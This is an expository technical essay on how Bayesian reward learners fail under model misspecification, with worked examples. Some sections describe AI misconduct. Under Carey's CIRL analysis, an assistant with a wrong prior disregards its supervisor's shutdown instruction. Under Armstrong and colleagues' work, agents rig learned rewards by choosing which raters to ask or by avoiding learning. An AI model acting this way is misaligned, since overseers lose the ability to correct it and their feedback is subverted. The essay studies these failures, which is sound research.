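Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result. Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk called this set the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct and identifiable, the set contains only the truth. The theorem explains why the uniform prior between 0.5 and 1.5 led to an estimate of 0.5, the closest value to zero that the prior allowed.

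Suppose that raters in the length example choose as if each unit of length were worth 0.3 units of reward, although the true b is zero, and the learner's model has no term for this bonus. The readings of b then average 0.3, and the KL divergence is smallest at b = 0.3. If the prior mean is m, the expected estimate after n readings is

0.3 + (m − 0.3) / (1 + n/100)

| Observations | Estimate, prior mean 1 | Estimate, prior mean −1 | Learner's own standard deviation | Standard deviations from first estimate to the truth |
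|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| 900 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 5.9 |
| 9,900 | 0.307 | 0.287 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 999,900 | 0.3001 | 0.2999 | 0.002 | 150 |

The gap between the two learners closes exactly as it did when the raters were unbiased. The learner that starts at −1 passes through the right answer after about 330 readings, then moves away from it with further data.

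A learner with few hypotheses can reach the right conclusion despite a small error of this kind. Suppose it considers only two rates at which people pick the longer of two equally accurate answers: 50%, if length is irrelevant, and 73%, if b is 1. A bonus of 0.3 produces a rate of 57%. The divergences are 0.011 for the first hypothesis and 0.057 for the second, so the learner correctly concludes that length is irrelevant. If the bonus were larger than 0.49 (a rate of 62%), it would wrongly conclude that b is 1.

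At exactly 62% the hypotheses fit equally badly, but the learner is still likely to become confident in one of them. The log odds follow a random walk, and after 10,000 comparisons their standard deviation is about 49. More than nine learners in ten would then be at least 99% sure of one hypothesis, with about half of them favoring each. *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this Berk's paradox. Berk showed that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on any fixed distribution over them.

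### When the posterior settles, and how fast

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out the speed. Let P* be the distribution in the model closest to P₀ in KL divergence, and let d be a measure of distance between distributions. Write p and p* for the densities of P and P*. The theorem assumes independent observations from P₀, a finite divergence between P₀ and P*, and a finite average of p/p* under P₀ for every P in the model. It also requires numbers ε_n that tend to zero while nε_n² tends to infinity, and a constant L > 0, such that for all n

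Π(B(ε_n)) ≥ e^(−Lnε_n²)

N(ε) ≤ e^(nε_n²) for all ε > ε_n

Here B(ε) is the set of distributions for which log(p*/p) has a mean and a mean square of at most ε² under P₀. N(ε) is the smallest number of convex sets that cover all the distributions between ε and 2ε from P*. For every distribution in these sets, the average of (p/p*)^α under P₀ must be at most e^(−ε²/4) for some α between 0 and 1. Then, for every sufficiently large constant M, the expected value of

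Π(d(P, P*) ≥ Mε_n | X₁, …, X_n)

tends to zero. The first condition requires enough prior probability near P*, and the second limits the complexity of the model. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual KL support condition is not enough once the model is wrong.

Some wrong assumptions do no harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner estimating an unknown curve can still recover it after wrongly assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Likewise, in the length example, the estimate of b converges to the right value even if the noise in the readings is not normal, as long as it averages zero. The bonus is harmful because it changes the average.

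### Precise error bars around the wrong value

For models with a few parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe the whole posterior. With one parameter, it approaches

Normal(θ̂, 1/(nV))

where θ̂ is again the maximum likelihood estimate, and V, the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, replaces the Fisher information of the original theorem. The actual variance of θ̂ from one data set to another is J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log likelihood for one observation. In a correct model J equals V, so the two variances agree. In a misspecified model they generally differ, and a 95% credible interval (a range with posterior probability 95%) need not contain the value it is estimating 95% of the time.

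Suppose the learner in the length example assumes that the readings have variance 4 when their variance is 36. With enough data to make the prior negligible, its 95% intervals contain the long-run average only 49% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart's example shows that this percentage can be arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. *Variational bagging* (2025) starts from the same mismatch and looks for more reliable measures of uncertainty.

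Correcting the credible interval's width does not fix its location, so both the original and corrected intervals surround the best-fitting value, which is 0.3 here. After 9,900 readings with variance 4, the learner's 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.35 and excludes the true value.

### A posterior that fails to settle

A misspecified learner may not find even the best hypothesis it has. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this in a simulation in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise with mean zero. On tails, they record the point (0, 0) with no noise. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

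The best available hypothesis is the flat line y = 0, with a noise variance halfway between the two true levels. It gives the right average of y for every x, and the prior gives it substantial probability. Yet in the experiments, the posterior shifts toward curves of higher and higher degree as data accumulate. With 100 points, the estimated curve wiggles enough to predict badly. A learner that sees only the noisy points does well, so the easy points cause the error, even though they all lie exactly on the correct line.

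The posterior does this because it averages over many curves. When the curves all pass near (0, 0) but differ elsewhere, their average prediction is precise at zero and vague elsewhere. This matches the changing noise better than any single hypothesis can, so the mixture assigns more probability to the data than the flat line does. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The learner gets better at predicting probabilities but worse at estimating the average of y, which it would need to learn a reward. Preference data could have a similar structure if raters agreed perfectly on some kinds of pair and barely at all on others, while the learner assumed the same noise level for every pair.

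Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. The SafeBayes method chooses η by testing how well posteriors based on earlier data predict later data. It picks about 0.4 in this example and recovers good predictions. Treating η as another unknown and estimating it by Bayes' rule does not work, because doing so down-weights the data far too little.

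Grünwald and van Ommen's evidence is experimental, and they leave open how often real data cause the problem. In a related setting with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would. Down-weighting the data also makes an ordinary prior fade more slowly. In the length example, removing half the prior's effect takes 250 readings with η = 0.4 instead of 100, though the estimate still converges to 0.3.

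### Misreading what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour instead of from their choices between answers. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, list three things such a model can get wrong about a person: what they are able to do, what they know, and how far ahead they plan. For example, someone who wants a drink might walk to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that they wanted a walk.

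Their main example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and doing the work reduces her reward by one unit. The learner observes whether she works or relaxes each day and infers how much she values finishing. One learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it is very confident that finishing is worth less than one unit to her. When Alice finishes on the last possible day, the learner attributes her behavior to a high level of noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate losses of reward, and it never becomes confident that finishing is worth so little to her.

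When people follow long plans, a learner can easily reject the correct explanation of their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that has the right goal but gets some details of the plan wrong might predict only 98%. If each learner's confidence matches its accuracy, the wrong explanation gains an average of 0.042 in log odds per day. After 1,000 days of such behaviour, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of about 10^18, even though it would be a much worse guide to what the person wants.

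Steinhardt and Evans accept that looking at finer details, such as which books the person studies, could help the learner find the correct explanation, but they warn that simple models have often predicted better than models of the underlying mechanism. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argues against the hope that ever more accurate models of behaviour will eventually produce the right values, even with unlimited data. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Christiano imagines a learner that knows everything a person would do, but this learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. It still needs an account of which actions are mistakes. A perfect predictor of the person reproduces those mistakes, so an assistant meant to do better than the person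 cannot get that account from predictive accuracy alone.

### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined which wrong behavioural models still lead to acceptable rewards, assuming unlimited data. Suppose the learner assumes model f while the person's behaviour follows model g. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

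- Whenever f gives the same policy for two rewards, those rewards are equivalent.
- f and g are different.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- If f applied to R₁ gives the same policy as g applied to R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

They use two meanings of "equivalent". In the weaker sense, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense, if they rank all policies in the same order. Their main theorems cover three common behavioural models. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β measures rationality. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that people maximise reward plus a weighted bonus for acting unpredictably. The third assumes that people always act optimally.

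| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | g may be any other model that gives every action positive probability and makes exactly the optimal actions the most probable | g may differ only in β |
| Maximal causal entropy | g must give the policy that f would give for some reward with the same optimal policies | g may differ only in the weight on unpredictability |
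| Perfect optimality | None | None; the data do not determine the ranking even when the model is correct |

Each entry is both necessary and sufficient. The value of β, or of the weight on unpredictability, may even vary with the reward. The first entry for perfect optimality applies to a learner that sees every optimal action in each state, because seeing only some of them does not determine the optimal policies.

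The Boltzmann-rational model is thus fairly robust if people's most common choice is also their best one. The length bonus breaks this condition when the padding is large enough. If one answer is a unit more accurate and the other is two units longer, the bonus adds only 0.6, and most raters still choose the accurate answer. If the other is four units longer, the bonus is 1.2, and most choose the padded one. The majority switches when the difference in length passes about 3.3 units.

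Another theorem covers errors in the discount factor γ and in the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a behavioural model gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with its own γ. If the learner's γ differs from the person's, the model is not robust, even in the weaker sense, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Similarly, if moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected value doesn't affect a behavioural model, that model is not robust to any error in the outcome probabilities.

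The discount result follows from the ambiguity of the reward. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.91 and the person uses 0.90. The learner cannot rule out from its data that 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) has been added to the reward, for any function Φ. With γ = 0.90, the harmless addition is 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves an extra 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the learned reward contains a spurious bonus of 10 for entering it. A prior that rules out such extreme rewards can limit this error, and Skalse and Abate note that the theorem can fail if the learner knows that only one transition has any reward.

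The 2023 results count any difference in the optimal policies as a failure, so they leave open whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between the learned reward and the true one. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, ignores the scale of the rewards, and is zero only when both rewards rank all policies identically. A model is ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Their later work shows that none of the three standard models is robust to small perturbations of the observed policy.

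If a nearly indifferent person picks the longer answer 50.1% of the time, a learner infers a slight liking for length. If a small disturbance reduces the rate to 49.9%, it infers a slight dislike. The two rewards point in opposite directions, so the distance between them is 1. This is a worst case, and the mistake does little harm as long as length varies only a little. But an optimiser that can add unlimited padding or remove all detail could turn even a slight preference in the wrong direction into a serious error.

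### Misspecification and willingness to be corrected

A value-learning system has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction if the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the system can lose this reason when programmers make a mistake in the prior or in the set of reward functions. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a setting in which a system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance.

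Suppose an assistant has the restricted prior from the length example, which allows only values of b between 0.5 and 1.5, and is about to add one unit of padding that would reduce accuracy by 0.4 units. Under every value of b it considers possible, the padding increases total reward by at least 0.1 units. If its supervisor tells it to stop, it can only treat the instruction as a mistake, however often the supervisor repeats it. An assistant whose prior included b = 0 could learn from the same instruction that padding has no value.

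Misspecification can therefore disable the correction a developer would use to fix it. Carey recommends shutdown guarantees that rely on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working correctly, because an entire prior and reward model are much harder to get right.

### Biases that raters share

For preference data, the harm depends on whether raters' errors cancel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under strain, for instance after hours of reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a supportive answer by δ, the average chance rises by fδ, however many labels are collected.

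With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the supportive answer an extra 0.12 units of reward. Half the labels would have to come from affected raters to produce the 0.3 bonus in the length example. Preference optimisation can enlarge the effect. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

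Shared working conditions also make the data less informative than they look. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each rater gives one label, and the correlation within a group is 0.1. The labels then carry only as much information as about 48 independent ones. A 95% interval calculated as if all the labels were independent would contain the long-run average about a third of the time. The shift would be the same size even if the raters were independent.

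All of these figures come from assumed values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured f, δ or the correlation in preference data, and they present the bias as a hypothesis. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. They plan a pilot study on three versions of Tülu 3, but it would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, not whether the raters' state caused that style. The arithmetic is sound for any shared bias, so the reason to check for one does not depend on this particular cause. The bias could also pass from one model to another when a model, instead of a person, judges the answers.

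### Better models of human error

Researchers can make the assumptions more accurate. The learner that allowed for procrastination did much better than the one that assumed rationality, and psychologists have documented many other errors that a model could include. A learner could also learn people's errors from tasks with known rewards, as described earlier. Skalse accepts that both approaches can reduce misspecification, but expects neither to eliminate it. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

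In the length example, the developer can improve the model by adding a term c for the raters' bonus. Ordinary readings then determine only the sum b + c, which is 0.3. To separate b from c, the developer needs some trusted readings, which come from choices that the bonus does not affect. Experts with plenty of time or tasks with checkable answers might provide these. If the learner has no prior information about c, its standard deviation for b after m trusted readings is about 2/√m, however many ordinary readings it has. For 400 trusted readings, this is 0.1.

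A richer model reduces the bias only to the extent that its own assumptions are correct. If the bonus c is the same everywhere, the developer can estimate it on checkable tasks and subtract it on the rest, which makes the ordinary data useful again. But if the bonus is 0.3 for mathematics and 0.5 for personal advice, subtracting 0.3 from both leaves an error of 0.2 for advice, and collecting more data on either task with the same raters will not remove it.

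### Comparing learners with trusted labels

If learners with different priors converge on the same estimate, but that estimate differs from trusted labels, this is a sign that their assumption about people is wrong. In the example with the 0.3 bonus, both learners estimate b to be close to 0.3 after 9,900 readings, but b is near zero according to the trusted labels. The remaining error therefore does not come from the prior.

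The trusted sample need not be large. When two answers are equally accurate but one is a unit longer, a bonus of 0.3 makes ordinary raters choose the longer one 57% of the time. If unbiased raters would choose it half the time, about 350 trusted comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Halving the bonus roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

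Held-out data from the same raters would not reveal the problem. A learner with b = 0.3 predicts the held-out choices better than one with the correct value of zero, by 0.011 in log probability per comparison, so a developer who selected models by held-out accuracy would choose the biased one. Retraining a reward model against a known exploit has the same weakness if the new labels come from people who also fall for the exploit.

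## When the learner influences the data it learns from

The calculations so far assume that the learner's beliefs don't affect which comparisons it receives, but many systems influence their own data. A chatbot that favours long answers mostly shows people long answers, so it gets little feedback on short ones. An error can then prevent the learner from getting the evidence that would correct it, even if the prior allows the truth and the learner's model of people is right.

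The convergence theorems fail here because a learner that keeps choosing an option for which the rival hypotheses predict the same results can collect data forever without learning more about which is true. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) proves that the beliefs of a seller deciding between two models of demand always converge, whatever prices the seller charges, but not necessarily to the truth.

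### A better option that the learner never tries

Suppose an assistant can answer a certain kind of question in a long or a short style. Users approve of 60% of the long answers, and the assistant has estimated that rate accurately from experience. Users would approve of 90% of the short answers, but the assistant's prior for that rate is Beta(1, 3), which has a mean of 0.25. If the assistant is greedy, it always picks the style with the higher estimate, so it writes only long answers and gets no data on short ones. After a million answers, its estimate for the short style is still 0.25, and it has received about 300,000 fewer approvals than it would have with short answers.

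This prior is very weak, equivalent to four observations. Four approved short answers in a row would raise the estimate to 5/8, enough to make the learner switch, but the learner never writes a short answer.

Planning ahead does not always help. Under the prior, short answers have a 6.4% probability of beating long ones. Averaged over the prior, knowing the true rate would add only 0.0064 approvals to each later answer, while trying one short answer would lose an expected 0.35 approvals. If the learner discounts each successive answer by a factor of 0.98, all later answers count for as much as 49 answers now. The discounted gain from perfect knowledge would then be at most 0.31 approvals, less than the expected loss from the trial. Given its prior and discount factor, the learner's optimal plan is never to try a short answer.

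Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller choosing from a finite set of prices. According to Harrison and colleagues, he showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Easley and Kiefer extended the result in 1988 to much more general sets of choices.

A seller can also get stuck at a suboptimal price even when that price yields plenty of sales data. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, and wants the most revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. A sale is then equally likely under both formulas, so neither sales nor refusals change the seller's probability of 2/3. The seller earns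 an average of 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

### Dogmatic priors

AIXI is the standard theoretical model of an agent that gives positive prior probability to every computable environment. It chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for almost any policy, good or bad, some prior of this kind makes AIXI follow it.

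Their construction starts with a computable policy π, such as always writing long answers, and an ordinary prior over all computable environments. Averaging the environments' predictions under this prior gives a mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell. The new mixture is

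ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive probability, so the new prior passes the support check.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V be the discounted average reward that ξ predicts if the agent continues with π after a given history. By the theorem, if the agent has followed π throughout that history and V > ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′.

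In the proof, ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Following π has value V, which is more than ε. Deviating has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε = 0.05, the agent gives hell a constant probability of about 95% and will stay with a policy of value 0.1 even if another would earn nearly 1.

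The condition on rewards means that an agent may stop following π once it expects almost no reward from it, because it would then give up little by trying something else. Otherwise, Leike and Hutter conclude, "the bias of AIXI's prior is retained indefinitely". A learner that only predicts a computable sequence does not have this problem, because changing its universal prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it fails to learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

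Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal prior, so that objection does not yet rule it out. An ordinary prior can also have the same effect, as the example of the assistant with the Beta(1, 3) prior shows.

### Exploration, and when it is safe

The simplest remedy is to make the learner try every option occasionally. Suppose the assistant writes a short answer 1% of the time. After m short answers, the expected error in its estimate is 0.65 × 4/(4 + m). The estimate passes 0.6 after about five short answers, which takes about 500 answers in all. If the prior had been right, this exploration would have reduced approvals by only 0.0035 per answer.

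Thompson sampling adjusts exploration automatically. Before each answer, the learner draws a random value for each option from its posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. The assistant would write a short answer 6.4% of the time at first, 18% after one approved short answer, 32% after two and 58% after four. If users disliked the short answers, the rate would fall.

Harrison and colleagues prove a similar result for pricing. A seller who always chooses prices at which the two models' predictions differ by at least a fixed amount finds the right model exponentially fast. They also give two modified versions of the greedy policy whose total expected loss stays bounded however many customers arrive.

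These remedies work because a bad answer or a bad price does little harm and another customer soon arrives. With ε = 0.05, Thompson sampling would draw an environment other than ν about 5% of the time, and one deviation from π would show whether hell was real. If it was, the agent would never receive any reward again. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an algorithm that adds bursts of exploration to AIXI. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, but to achieve this it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, where acting optimally may be easy even though the rewards are terrible.

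In one class of environments where the agent can always return to any state, an ordinary Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour without added exploration, as long as it plans further and further ahead over time.

### Rewards that an agent can steer

The assistant above could see each approval and gained nothing from a wrong estimate. An agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it may gain from one, because some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

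A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely reveal those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each environment μ such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. A process is unriggable if the expected value of the reward function that the agent will end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian learner cannot expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction.

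Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the parent names. If the parents are sure to agree, asking reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the two answers are independent and each is equally likely to be either career, the process is unriggable but the child can still influence it.

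In a small simulated world, a robot earns 10 for reaching some money if "banker" is correct and 1 for reaching a stethoscope if "doctor" is correct. Each move loses it 0.1. The father stands closer than the mother, but the mother's answer counts as the truth. Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with one whose reward is fixed by what the mother would say if asked.

| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Return it expects | True return | Return of the other agent |
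|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids learning. It can count the money at half value only as long as it asks nobody, so it doesn't ask.

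An assistant that chose its own raters could behave similarly. If hurried raters reward padding and experts reward accuracy, and padding is easier to produce, the assistant gets more reward by asking the hurried raters. Exploration would not fix this, because the assistant may already know how the experts would rate its answers.

The remedy in the simulation was to define the reward by a counterfactual, such as the answer people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues show that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires developers to settle a great deal in advance. They also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and developers usually want to be able to modify it.

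### Learners that teach one another

Language models increasingly learn from text and labels that earlier models produced. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed a chain of this kind as a model of how languages change. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, chooses a hypothesis and generates data for the next. All the learners share the same prior, know how their predecessor produces data, and choose by sampling a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, if the chain can move between all the hypotheses, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, however much data each learner sees.

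Suppose one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The hypothesis and the data it generates then have the joint distribution P(h)P(d | h). The next learner draws its hypothesis from P(h | d), so its hypothesis and the data have the same joint distribution. Its hypothesis is therefore also a draw from the prior. Standard results on Markov chains then show that the distribution of hypotheses approaches the prior from any starting point.

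In the length example, the prior for b has a mean of 1 and is worth 100 observations. Suppose the first learner gets 900 readings from real people, whose true b is zero, and each later learner gets 900 readings from its predecessor. The first learner's expected estimate is 0.1, and every later learner moves a tenth of the way back towards 1. After k learners, the expected estimate is

1 − 0.9^k

It passes 0.5 at the seventh learner and 0.9 at the twenty-second. With 9,900 readings per learner, it takes 69 learners to get back to 0.5. Every generation applies the prior again, but the original data count only once.

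If learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one, the chain can exaggerate the prior. In Griffiths and Kalish's example with two languages, suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and each learner sees one example. If the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%, learners in a chain of samplers speak it 60% of the time in the long run, while those in a chain of maximisers speak it 95% of the time. The figure for maximisers is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%.

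Fresh data from people stop the drift. If each learner in the length example also gets m new readings from people, the expected bias settles at 1/(1 + m/100), the same bias that the new readings would leave on their own. The number of readings from its predecessor doesn't affect this long-run value.

### Chains of language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to measure the priors of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. The model's weights never changed. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, and the answers settled into stable distributions that resembled those of human volunteers. On a task about coins, the chains ended near 0%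 or 100% heads.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation for the coin result. A model that repeats the observed share of heads isn't sampling from a posterior. The share in its chain varies randomly until a run of tosses comes up all heads or all tails, and then stays there. A chain that starts from seven heads in ten ends at all heads 70% of the time, so the outcome depends on the starting data and isn't evidence of a prior. GPT-4o-mini followed this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar final distributions from every starting point, as the theorem predicts for samplers, and so did all the models on the lifespan task. Starting chains from different data is therefore a useful test of the sampling assumption.

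When the weights do change, the results depend on whether each generation starts again from the initial model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new generation on its predecessor's output. With supervised fine-tuning from the same initial model each time, the trait usually faded or stayed level, but it lasted for 20 generations when each was trained on many examples. Both outcomes fit the theory, because the initial model acts as the prior and more data per generation slows the return to it. Of the 270 runs that trained on documents instead of chat answers, only 12 strengthened the trait by the team's threshold of 15 points out of 100.

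In preference training, by contrast, traits grew stronger in most configurations, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation continued from the previous one's weights. Roe and colleagues used DPO, with the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's answers as rejected. Restarting from the initial model each time mostly prevented this growth. The labels always favoured the newest model, which real users might not do, so the experiment shows what a consistent preference for a model's own habits could cause, but not how often it occurs.

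Selecting the data by an outside standard can also change where a chain ends up. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time. A measure of how systematically sentence structure reflects meaning rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of comprehension and consistency prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. The experiment concerned language, not values, but the filter that prevented the decline brought in information from outside the chain.

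### Feedback between people and AI

The feedback loop can also include people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making independent observations. The AI learns from people's beliefs with trust λ₁, and each person learns from the AI with trust λ₂. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Nobody accounts for the AI's view already including their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

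On each round trip, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is at most 1, everyone converges to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.05, the number is 0.25, and the effect of early errors fades. With both at 0.2, it is 4. Above 1, the echo of people's early errors grows exponentially while the total weight of their own observations grows only in proportion to time, so new evidence arrives too late to matter. Qiu and colleagues point out that a large N does not guarantee this outcome, because people tend to trust each member of a bigger group less.

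They also simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged on a position near one end of the scale. The simulation included no new evidence, so it could not test whether facts would have broken the loop.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. After the team controlled for differences between heavy users, variety still fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Other changes around the time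 of the updates could explain the pattern, and a loss of variety does not show that people came to believe anything false. The mathematical result is sound for a community that double-counts its evidence, but it is not known whether trust in real communities exceeds the threshold.

### How much of the data would have arrived anyway?

A developer can test for all these problems by estimating what share of the learner's data it would still have collected with a different belief. When the learner selects its own comparisons, the developer can rerun the selection rule with a rival belief, find each kind of comparison's share of the data under the original and rival beliefs, and add up the smaller shares. A total of 100% means the belief had no effect on which comparisons the learner saw. For the greedy assistant, the total is zero, because a learner with the opposite belief would have written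 only short answers.

With 1% forced exploration, the total is 2%, which is low but may be enough. Out of 10,000 answers, about 100 are short ones that the assistant would have written whatever it believed, and they reduce the error in its estimate from 0.65 to 0.025. Whether the bias fades depends on the number of such observations for the disputed option. The bias is not fading if that number stays flat while the data set grows and the learner is as uncertain about the option as it was at the start.

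In a chain of models, readings from a predecessor should not count in the formula, because a predecessor with different beliefs would have produced different readings. If each learner gets 900 readings from its predecessor and 100 from people, only the 100 count, and half the bias remains. Readings from people whose opinions have shifted under the system's influence should not count either. Rerunning the selection rule cannot show how these people would have answered without that influence, so the developer needs labels from people who have not used the system.

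## Whether gradient descent forgets its starting point

The sixth check concerns the training method, which for most reward models and chatbots is gradient descent. It starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A bias in the starting weights fades only if these changes counteract it. For a linear model, algebra shows exactly which errors fade and how fast. For large networks, researchers disagree about how much of the starting point and early training persists. The answer also depends on whether they measure a model's accuracy, its individual answers or its internal representations.

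### The exact answer for a linear model

Suppose a model predicts w · x, a weighted sum of the features x, and learns from examples with targets y. Take the loss to be half the mean squared error. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − η × average of (w · x − y) x

Each step of gradient descent adds only multiples of the examples' feature vectors to the weights. If no example has a component in some direction, the weights never move in that direction.

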